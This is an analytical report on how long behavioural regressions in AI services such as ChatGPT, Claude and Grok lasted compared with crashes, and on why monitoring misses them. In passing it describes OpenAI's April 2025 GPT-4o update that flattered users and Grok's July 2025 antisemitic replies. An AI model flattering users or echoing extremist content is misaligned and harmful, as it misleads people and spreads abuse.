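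On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report, followed on 27 October, 24 days after the update and too late to warn anyone at the release. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that the update cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing safety results for an update to GPT-5.6, including comparisons with earlier models.

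The release notes are a weaker point. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced five updates to the tone or style of its GPT-5 models. Each entry briefly described what had improved, such as fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers, but none listed a known limitation in the model's behaviour.

The notes also describe a fault that lasted much longer than the flattering update. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends reasoning before it answers in two of the settings users can choose. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later, and did not say how it had discovered the error. People who chose Extended for more careful answers would have received normal-looking answers after less reasoning.

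### The GPT-6 Luna update

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that ChatGPT uses for people on the free plan, on the cheap Go plan or without an account. The update was meant to make answers shorter and less flattering, almost the opposite of what had happened in April 2025. OpenAI also published an addendum to the model's safety report, now listed on its *Deployment safety* page. Infobae reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures.

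OpenAI showed the factual error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for its health tests, where a higher score is better.

| Test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

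The average answer became about 12% shorter, falling from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. Shorter answers leave out more, which might explain some of the lower health scores, but the main HealthBench score fell even after the adjustment for length. The 3.05-point drop on MentalHealthBench is probably not just chance. The new score has a standard error (a measure of how much a result varies by luck) of about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

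OpenAI had measured this regression before it released the update, so the time to detection was zero. It judged the new version good enough and published the results the same day. That was better disclosure than in April 2025, when it launched a flattering model without testing for flattery. But although OpenAI had listed hallucination among the problems that could block a launch, it had never set the level of error that would do so, and it released this update anyway. OpenAI could point out that the new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.

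The disclosure was also incomplete on flattery, the April 2025 fault. According to Infobae, the specialist site Mixed noted that OpenAI's announcement contained no sample conversations and no comparative results on flattery, so readers had evidence of the update's drawbacks but not its benefits. Ordinary users were unlikely to see even the drawbacks. At the end of October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the general list of changes to the product, had an entry for 29 October about larger usage allowances but none about Luna. Press coverage drew on the addendum and separate notes on models.

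Users on the free and Go plans probably kept the less accurate version for some time. In late November OpenAI gave paying subscribers a newer model, GPT-6.2, which it described as much less prone to hallucination. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported that the company had not set a date for bringing it to those plans.

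## How long did the Claude quality regressions of 2025 and 2026 last?

Anthropic has published dates for six faults that made its Claude models give worse answers, three in the summer of 2025 and three in the spring of 2026. The shortest lasted four days and the longest about seven weeks. The 2025 faults were in the servers that run Claude, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read, edit and run code on a programmer's computer. None came from retraining a model, unlike the flattery in OpenAI's model.

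### Three server faults in 2025

Claude writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. The model calculates how probable every possible next token is, and the server picks one of the more likely ones. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A fault can therefore worsen the answers of one model on one kind of chip without affecting other users.

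The longest of the 2025 faults sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On 5 August, ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began to reach those servers by mistake, which made the answers worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing (how incoming requests are shared among servers) and accidentally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

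On 9 September Anthropic told customers that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests. Eight days later it added that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Both statements can be true, because a programmer sends many requests and the 30% includes anyone who had even one misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, badly configured servers handled some users' whole conversations, while other users saw nothing unusual.

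Anthropic released the corrected routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The correction reached all of the company's own platform on 16 September and the last cloud service on 18 September, so the fault lasted up to 44 days.

The second server fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its Google chips. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Sonnet 4 for eight days, until 2 September.

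The fault ended sooner for customers using the larger Opus models. The 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1 that Willison wrote about is almost certainly the same one, since the models and dates match. If so, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 on 28 August and left it in Sonnet 4 for another five days. Anthropic's September account also gives 28 August as the end date for Opus 4, but on 29 August the company wrote, in the notice that IsDown copied, that it was still rolling that model back.

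The token-selection fault had the most complicated history. Before picking a token, the server narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. Sorting the full list takes time when the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the improbable tokens. If the approximation drops the best next word, with a probability of 0.9, the server has to choose between poor ones with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04.

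Anthropic had seen something similar in December 2024, when its servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround. Its engineers later attributed the problem to a difference in rounding. The chips did some steps with 16-bit numbers and others with more precise 32-bit numbers, so two steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 the engineers released new code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Under certain conditions, this bug made the approximate method return completely wrong candidates.

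Anthropic dates that release to 25 August in one place in its account and to 26 August in another. Its status page also gives 26 August, so the later date is more likely. Anthropic withdrew the code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September (5 September on the status page) and from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there.

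### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code that also affected related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Companies that connected their own software directly to Claude's models were not affected.

The earliest change was to the default "effort" setting, which controls how much reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. More reasoning usually gives better answers but takes longer and uses up more of a subscriber's allowance. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic says it reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days later.

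The reversal came later than that for many users. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, the version of 7 April restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, and for people using Claude through an API key or a cloud platform. That entry does not mention individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Their default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 went back to high in the week covered by Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026), an outside summary of the release, dates the change to 22 April. These subscribers were therefore affected for up to 49 days, until two days after the date by which Anthropic wrote that it had resolved all three issues.

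The 34-day figure may be too long for some customers, whose start date is less certain. In its March release note, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces, Anthropic applied medium effort only to Opus 4.6, and only for Max and Team subscribers. It must have extended the setting to other customers separately.

A bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning began on 26 March. In a long coding session, the reasoning behind each step normally stays in the conversation history, which goes back to the model with every new message. To save work, Anthropic keeps recently processed history in a cache, but drops it after a period of inactivity, so the servers have to process the whole history again when a user resumes an old session. Anthropic meant to reduce this work by deleting the old reasoning once, when a session had been idle for more than an hour.

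Instead, the program deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. For example, Claude might work out that it must keep an old function because another program depends on it. If the programmer then went to lunch, Claude could lose that reason and remove the function while tidying up. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also meant that the cached history no longer matched, so the servers had to process more text. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

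The last change was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7. The new model was wordy, so the instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (steps in which it runs a command or opens a file) and to 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed it on 20 April because it had made Claude worse at coding.

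One user disputes that last date. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit post by the user, who found instructions about brevity still in the system prompt after the announced removal. He may have found a different instruction, because the phrase he quotes, "short and concise", does not appear in the line Anthropic withdrew. InfoQ also treats the success of his workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but this is weak evidence because the workaround targeted five habits at once and he judged the results himself.

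### The six exposures

| Fault | Start | End | Exposure | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; 18 September on the last cloud service | 30 days; at most 44 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August for Opus 4.1; 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 56.5 hours; 8 days | Share not published |
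| Wrong choice of token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 or 10 days; 17 or 18 days | Share not published |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April for business and API customers; 22 April for Pro and Max | 34 days; 49 days | Users who kept the default, as most did |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
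| Limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Claude Code on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so the end dates for 2026 are the days Anthropic released a corrected version. Anyone who had switched off automatic updates would have kept the fault longer.

The faults overlapped in both years. All three server faults were active from 26 August to 2 September 2025. In 2026, a Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 and kept the default effort was affected by at least one of that year's three faults at all times from 4 March to 22 April.

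### Why it took weeks to accept that something was wrong

Users began to complain in early August 2025, around the time the misrouting started. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and more persistent. So for about three weeks of the 30-day exposure, the company could not tell these complaints from the usual ones. It may not have opened a formal incident until September, because on 9 September it wrote that it had opened one "last week".

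Complaints about Claude were also a poor guide at that time. At first more than 99% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, and customers had other reasons to be unhappy. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, admits to capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Users also complain when nothing has changed, or when nobody can show a change. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in late 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and that OpenAI denied making significant changes.

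People who accuse Anthropic of making Claude worse often say it does so to save money on computing. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that Anthropic responded in September that it never lowers quality on purpose because of demand. Complaints about motive give engineers little to check, and the examples in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* from spring 2026 are no more helpful. One user complained of slow replies, another complained of "superficial" ones, and a third could not decide whether the model had got worse or had trouble with very long conversations.

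Anthropic's tests did not show the 2025 faults, although they should have been more reliable than the complaints. Before a release, the company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and tried the change on a small group. A fault that misrouted 0.8% of requests could still go undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has 1,000 tasks and a healthy model passes 80% of them. Even if every misrouted request failed, the score would fall by only 0.64 points, to 79.36%. The score's standard error is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score could have fallen by as much as 12.8 points, but only a test running on the live servers at the time would have shown it. Anthropic later promised to run its evaluations continuously on live systems.

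Claude's ability to recover from mistakes hid the faults too. If Claude made a syntax error and then corrected it, the program would still pass an evaluation that scores only the final result, even though the user saw the error and waited for the correction.

In 2026 Anthropic started looking into complaints much sooner, in early March, just after it released the lower effort setting. It again found them hard to tell from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a build for testing new features, so their experience did not reliably reflect what customers had. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

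### Why finding the cause took longer for some faults than others

For the misrouted requests, recognising the problem took up most of the time that users were exposed to it. Complaints jumped on 29 August, and Anthropic released the fix six days later. Its engineers did not immediately connect the jump with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. They may also have had another explanation for the complaints, because the company told customers about the fault in Opus the same day.

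Because the faults overlapped, the complaints were contradictory. One user might report foreign characters, another poor reasoning and a third no trouble, and the mix differed between platforms. An engineer looking for a single cause would not have found one that explained every report.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read customers' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers. The limits are reasonable, and the 2026 case suggests that a company can work within them by using conversations that users submit. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team diagnosed one group of complaints by reading five transcripts that a user had submitted.

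The compiler bug was hard to study even when engineers had an example of it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. InfoQ quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn criticising Anthropic for an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. A test comparing the approximate method with an exact one might have caught the bug, but only with the right batch size and model configuration, because the method worked correctly in other cases.

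Users were exposed to the deleted-reasoning bug for 15 days, and Anthropic took "over a week" of that time to find and confirm the cause. If the search began as soon as the company recognised the problem, recognition took less than eight days and the search took about half of the 15 days or more.

The search was slow because the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and because two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was an internal test of how the servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tried the public version missed it. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test.

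Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. This is weak evidence that review would have prevented the fault, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after introducing the bug. Anthropic also did not publish how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

Users had no easy way to learn that the bug had been fixed. Anthropic lists dozens of changes in the 10 April version but does not plainly describe this fix. It published an explanation 13 days later.

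### The lower effort setting was a decision

Anthropic lowered the effort setting on purpose and announced the change, so it never had to search for the cause. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it judged this a worthwhile trade-off. The release note called medium effort the "sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

Anthropic wrote that users began to report a less intelligent Claude Code soon after the change. The company first tried to make users more aware of the effort setting. It added notices at startup and a control for choosing the effort level, and brought back a keyword that asks for more reasoning on a single message. Most users still stayed on the medium default, but this was poor evidence that they liked it, because people tend to keep defaults.

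Shortly before the first reversal, Cherny was still defending the choice. Posting as bcherny, he replied to an analysis of session logs by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, which TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* describes. He said that a dialog had told users about the change and let them opt out, and that Claude Code had displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. One programmer answered that he had not known about the new default until the quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work.

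In the same post, Cherny said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers. The company made that change on 7 April, and later called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff". The 34 days are therefore the time Anthropic took to change its mind. Engineers could have restored the old default on any of those days, and better monitoring would have added little to what they had measured before the release.

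Some users were better off with medium effort, since they waited less and their allowances lasted longer. People can disagree about whether the change was a fault, whereas Thai characters in an English answer clearly were one. The change does fit the definition of a behavioural regression, because the answers looked normal but were slightly worse on Anthropic's own tests. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April that it never intentionally degrades its models, unless the statement covers only the models and not the settings shipped with them.

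### One line of instructions and a 3% drop

The limit on answer length is the only one of the six faults that Anthropic says a test exposed. The company had tried the instruction internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran had shown a regression. While investigating the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction at once.

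The harm was therefore measurable, but the earlier tests missed it because they covered too narrow a range of tasks. Anthropic had several weeks before 16 April to run the broader set of tests, but ran it only after customers had complained about other changes.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give its size or say how many others showed no drop. Anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will see a few scores fall by chance. A drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though both presumably attempted the same tasks. Small drops also take many tasks to confirm. If a model passes 80% of tasks and a change cuts this to 77%, each version needs to attempt about 1,500 tasks before the difference is twice its standard error.

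An average can also make a fault look milder than it was for the people affected. A 3-point drop could mean that every answer got a little worse, or that Claude began failing completely on three tasks in every hundred. The second kind of drop would produce fewer but angrier complaints.

Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods for any change that might make Claude less capable, so that the change runs for a small share of users for a set time before it reaches more people. In September 2025 it had promised better tests of its servers, which may have helped it confirm immediately in April 2026 that the servers were working properly. But those improvements did not cover the settings and instructions in Claude Code, where the new faults were.

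### Causes missing from the list

The three changes may not account for everything users noticed in 2026. The five transcripts Cherny read came from sessions already set to high effort, so the lower default could not explain the problems in them. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as the version number of a payment company's software, but it had been right on the turns with long reasoning.

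Cherny suggested turning the feature off as a temporary fix. One user reported a huge improvement, but another got similarly poor results with it off and posted more sessions for Anthropic to examine. Five transcripts are too few to settle the matter, and Cherny said only that his team was investigating.

Reddit users also suspected, according to InfoQ, that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than people expect, and shows this only in its detailed logs. Anthropic addressed neither suspicion in its April account. Adaptive thinking had been the default since 9 February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If it did cause some of the bad answers, the fault reached users 23 days before Anthropic lowered the effort setting, and the company has not said when it ended.

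## Is the gap really explained by the kind of fault?

The four crashes stayed live for between 40 minutes and just under five hours, and the seven behavioural regressions for between 56.5 hours and 49 days.

| Fault | Exposure | Time to detection | First signal | Who reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash: CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | At most 78 minutes | Not published | CrowdStrike; crashed machines needed separate repair |
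| Crash: OpenAI, December 2024 | At most 4 h 47 min | 22 minutes | Automated alerts | OpenAI |
| Crash: Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 40 minutes | About 2 minutes | Probably an automated alert | Google |
| Crash: Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 h 25 min | 26 minutes | Automated test | Cloudflare |
| Regression: flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 5 days | 2 to 4 days | Testers' unease before release | OpenAI |
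| Regression: misrouted Claude requests, August 2025 | 30 days; at most 44 | About 3 weeks | Users' complaints | Anthropic |
| Regression: corrupted Claude output, August 2025 | 56.5 hours to 8 days | Not published | Users' complaints | Anthropic |
| Regression: wrong choice of token in Claude, August 2025 | 9 to 18 days | Not published | Users' complaints | Anthropic |
| Regression: lower effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | 34 to 49 days | Zero | Anthropic's tests before release | Anthropic |
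| Regression: deleted reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | 15 days | Probably under 8 days | Users' complaints | Anthropic |
| Regression: length limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | 4 days | At most 4 days | A broader evaluation | Anthropic |

Five days is roughly 90 times as long as CrowdStrike's 78 minutes, and the 30 days of misrouted Claude requests are roughly 550 times as long. These ratios depend heavily on the crash used for comparison. Five days is only about 25 times as long as OpenAI's December outage.

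Most of the gap comes from detection. Cloudflare took 26 minutes to detect its fault and about three hours to reverse it, while OpenAI took about three days to detect the flattery and two to reverse it. OpenAI therefore took about 170 times as long as Cloudflare to detect its fault, but only about 16 times as long to reverse it.

The vendor reversed the fault in every case (last column), so who reversed it cannot explain the difference. The first signals did differ. Automated checks probably raised the alarm in all three crashes with a known or likely first signal, whereas in the regressions the alarm came from people or from tests that staff chose to run.

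The kind of fault does not fully explain why crashes tend to be found and undone faster than behavioural regressions. Behavioural faults have ended within hours, and ordinary programs have given wrong results for years.

### Wrong answers that lasted hours

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* describes answers that mixed English, Spanish and gibberish, or repeated one phrase until it filled the screen. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation released that day had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses its next token, causing it to choose the wrong tokens on some configurations of graphics chips.

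OpenAI posted its first notice at 23:40 UTC and wrote seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. It gave the release date but not the hour, so detection took less than 24 hours and may have taken far less.

The end of the fault is harder to date. OpenAI's status page now gives 07:14 UTC on 21 February, but Gizmodo reported at the time that OpenAI had marked the incident as resolved at 11:14 a.m. in New York (16:14 UTC). Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* also reported that more than 16 hours passed before OpenAI posted that ChatGPT was back to normal. The two resolution times are exactly nine hours apart, so one is probably a clerical or time-zone error. The fault lasted at least seven and a half hours and at most about 40 hours.

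This fault only partly fits the definition of a behavioural regression. ChatGPT seems to have returned answers rather than error messages, so a monitor that counts errors would have recorded few or none. But any reader could see that the text was abnormal.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is a better test because its sentences were well formed. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. One was to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, so it echoed extremists.

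xAI wrote that it noticed the replies the next morning, and that the update had been live for 16 hours when it disabled the chatbot. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. News From The States reports that Grok went off after 5 p.m. Central time, which is the same hour, though that time may also come from xAI. Detection therefore took at most 13 hours, many of them overnight, and at least three more hours passed before the company switched Grok off.

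Users may have noticed the problem before xAI did. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a message from that day in which xAI credited the "millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. In its later statement, xAI wrote only that "we observed undesired responses".

Both faults lasted much less time than the flattery in GPT-4o. But even by the shortest estimates, each lasted longer than any of the four crashes.

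### A wrong formula that lasted almost 13 years

Washington State's prison department used an ordinary record-keeping program to work out when to release prisoners. For almost 13 years, the program gave some of them release dates that were too early.

Most prisoners in Washington state can take up to a third off their basic sentence through good behaviour, work and study. They must serve in full any extra term that a court adds, for example for using a weapon. In July 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the Department of Corrections had wrongly denied some prisoners with extra terms the credit they had earned for good behaviour in county jail. The department changed its software to comply, but the new formula gave too much credit.

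The Washington Governor's Office's *Investigative Report* (2016) illustrates the error with a basic sentence of 1,490 days. The prisoner should have been able to earn at most about 497 days off, but the software allowed about 543, so the prisoner would have left 46 days early.

The error remained even after the whole computer system was replaced in August 2008. It came to light in December 2012, when the department told a man that it was about to release the attacker who had stabbed his son. The man thought the date looked too early. According to the Washington State Senate's *Investigation of Department of Corrections Early-Release Scandal* (2016), he worked out by hand "in a matter of minutes" that it was 45 days too early, and contacted the department.

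The governor's investigators could not date the faulty change exactly, but thought the department had most likely finished it by March 2003. If so, detection took about nine years and nine months. The investigators' figure of more than ten years fits better with a count from the court ruling.

Reversal took another three years and one month, until 12 January 2016. A programmer and a tester had estimated that the software fix would take about 36 hours of work. But a government lawyer advised that the department could wait for the fix before recalculating other prisoners' dates, and the IT staff then postponed it 16 times. The total exposure was about 12 years and ten months, more than 150 times as long as the 30 days of misrouted Claude requests.

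The Washington Department of Corrections released about 3,000 prisoners early. It gives the average error as 59 days for releases from December 2011 to December 2015. A Washington State Senate committee linked two deaths to people who should still have been in prison.

This record is stronger than any vendor's account of its own fault. The governor's investigators interviewed 58 witnesses and searched more than 134,000 pages of documents, and the Senate committee investigated separately, using subpoenas and sworn testimony. Both found that the fault was discovered in December 2012 and that a three-year delay followed.

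The committee's majority objected to calling the error a software glitch, because the department had given its programmers the wrong instructions and the programs had followed them. The objection matters for deciding who was to blame, but it does not change how long the wrong dates lasted. The faults in Grok and in Claude Code's length limit were also mistakes in instructions.

### What makes a wrong answer easy to notice

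ChatGPT's nonsense and Claude's corrupted output make a useful comparison because they had similar causes, with an optimisation making the model choose tokens it should have rejected. ChatGPT produced long stretches of gibberish, and OpenAI acknowledged the fault within a day. Claude put only an occasional stray word or syntax error into an otherwise good answer, and the fault in Claude Sonnet 4 lasted eight days.

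A reader could dismiss a stray word in one Claude answer as an isolated slip, but a screen of gibberish is obviously a fault. That difference probably doesn't fully explain how long the two faults lasted, since Anthropic removed the corruption from Opus 4.1 after only 56.5 hours.

The wrong release dates in Washington were even harder to spot. An error of 46 days in 1,490 is about 3%, and a date 46 days too early looks like any other, so staff could have found the error only by working out the right date themselves.

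OpenAI's faults show the same pattern, and comparing faults within one company removes some of the differences between vendors. OpenAI took 22 minutes to detect its crash, less than a day to detect the gibberish and two to four days to detect the flattery. Its staff and tools may have changed between those faults, so the order is weak evidence at best.

The share of users affected also matters. Anthropic fixed the misrouting of Claude requests only after the share affected had grown and complaints had jumped. Anthropic reported that the share never rose above 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service, where the fault lasted about 37 days, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Complaints from so few people would almost certainly never have exposed the fault.

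But a fault can affect most of the people it could reach and still go unnoticed. Washington's Department of Corrections reviewed 1,530 releases from the last four years of the error, all of prisoners with extra terms. It found that 399 had never owed any time, so the software had released the other 1,131, about three in four, too early. GPT-4o's flattery also reached ChatGPT users in general and still lasted days.

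Those two cases were different because the people who received the wrong answer had little reason to object. Prisoners gained from an early release date, and any harm fell later on other people, who had not seen the calculation. The father in 2012 was unusual because he knew the date and had a strong reason to check it. Many ChatGPT users enjoyed the flattery, and any harm would come later. Grok, by contrast, posted its insults in public, so journalists and the people it insulted could read them at once.

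Much of the gap between crashes and regressions probably comes from how obvious the fault is, how many people it affects and how soon it hurts somebody who can complain. A crash is extreme in all three respects. A blue screen is unmistakable, most people who receive the faulty file are affected, and their work stops immediately. A behavioural fault that is obvious, widespread and immediately harmful can end within a day.

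The kind of fault still seems to make some difference. Grok's offensive replies were about as obvious as a behavioural fault can be, but xAI noticed them only the morning after the update went live at 11 p.m. Google's engineers began working on their outage within two minutes. An automated alert can wake an engineer at any hour, whereas xAI seems to have needed a person to read the replies. Two fast cases are too few to say how much of the remaining gap comes from this difference.

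### How far to trust the comparison

The table has only 11 faults. Six come from Anthropic, and those six are not independent. The three server faults of 2025 overlapped, and one investigation uncovered all three, so starting it a week earlier might have shortened them all. An average of so few faults would mostly reflect how one company handled two bad periods.

A much larger sample shows a much smaller gap. Chen and colleagues compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. The AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate on average, at 1.12 units of time against 0.65. The unit is unknown because Microsoft's policy kept the real numbers private. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others.

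Most of the serious AI incidents in that study were slow service or failed deployments, so it compares AI with other services rather than quiet faults with crashes. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a ratio of 1.7 is a reason not to treat 90 or 550 as typical.

The ratios also depend on when exposure is taken to begin. If CrowdStrike's exposure included the 142 days when the weakness lay dormant, it would be about 28 times as long as GPT-4o's. The dormant period can rarely be excluded for a regression, because vendors seldom know when a bad answer first hurt somebody.

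Vendors also decide which faults to explain. The four crashes in the table were enormous, whereas smaller faults often get only a notice too vague to classify. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) began on 27 October with a notice that warned of a "potential issue" in three of the company's programming interfaces but gave no symptom, cause or start time. "Degraded performance" could mean slow answers, which behave like a crash, or poor ones.

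Publication bias could make the intervals for regressions look longer or shorter than they really are. Vendors have little reason to write about a quiet fault they catch within an hour, so the shortest cases may be missing. They also cannot write about faults that nobody has found, so the longest cases are missing.

Undiscovered faults could make the average time to find a fault look much shorter than it is. Suppose companies release ten quiet faults on the same day, and five take 10 days to find while the other five take 1,000. A list of known faults made a year later would include only the first five, giving an average of 10 days when the true average is 505. Leaving out a few faults that lasted an hour would change the average far less.

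Washington's wrong formula would have been missing from any such list made before December 2012, when it had been in use for more than nine years. A commercial chatbot could not yet have a fault that old, because ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022. The published intervals for quiet faults are therefore probably too short, though nobody can say by how much. This hardly affects large crashes, because customers notice them whether or not the vendor does.

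## Why do ordinary monitors catch a crash and miss a change in behaviour?

Google's engineers were working on their June 2025 outage within two minutes, whereas Anthropic took about three weeks to accept that Claude had got worse. Both companies monitor their services around the clock, but ordinary monitoring collects numbers that change when a service crashes and usually stay the same when its answers get worse.

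### What a monitor counts

Server software logs each request with its response time and a status code, such as 200 for success or a code in the 500s for a server failure. Monitoring software uses these entries to calculate the error rate, the typical response time and the number of requests. Many systems also use heartbeats, short messages that each machine sends at regular intervals while it is running. Engineers set a limit for each number, and the software alerts whoever is on call when a number passes its limit.

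A crashed server returns errors or nothing, and a crashed computer stops sending heartbeats, so a crash shows up in these counts almost immediately. A wrong answer may change none of them. When the invented shop assistant wrongly refused a return on Monday at 14:00, the log might have recorded a response time of 1.2 seconds and code 200. The entry for a correct answer would have looked the same, because code 200 shows only that a reply was delivered, and nothing in the system checked the answer against the shop's policy.

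The same problem affects companies that use another company's AI model through an API, the interface that connects their software to the model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint (an address where a provider serves a model) can pass every availability and speed check even after the provider has changed the model's weights, software or hardware.

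Some changes even improve the monitored numbers. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, users waited less for answers, so a monitor of response times would have recorded an improvement.

### Why automatic switching does not help

Many companies put a gateway between their software and the AI models they use. If one provider returns errors or takes too long, the gateway sends requests to another. Engineers call this failover.

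Failover works for many crashes, but a gateway can misread an error. On 2 June 2026, according to the engineering blog techtrenches.dev, requests to OpenAI's Codex returned code 429 for about 50 minutes. That code normally means a customer has sent too many requests, so many programs respond by waiting. This time the cause was a faulty rate limiter at OpenAI, and a gateway that waited would have stayed with the broken service.

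A gateway doesn't switch providers when answers get worse, because it logs each one as a success. It would have kept sending requests to the same provider when Claude requests were misrouted in August 2025. Failover can also cause a quiet fault. If the backup is a weaker model, customers get worse answers for as long as the gateway uses it, and each answer still counts as a success.

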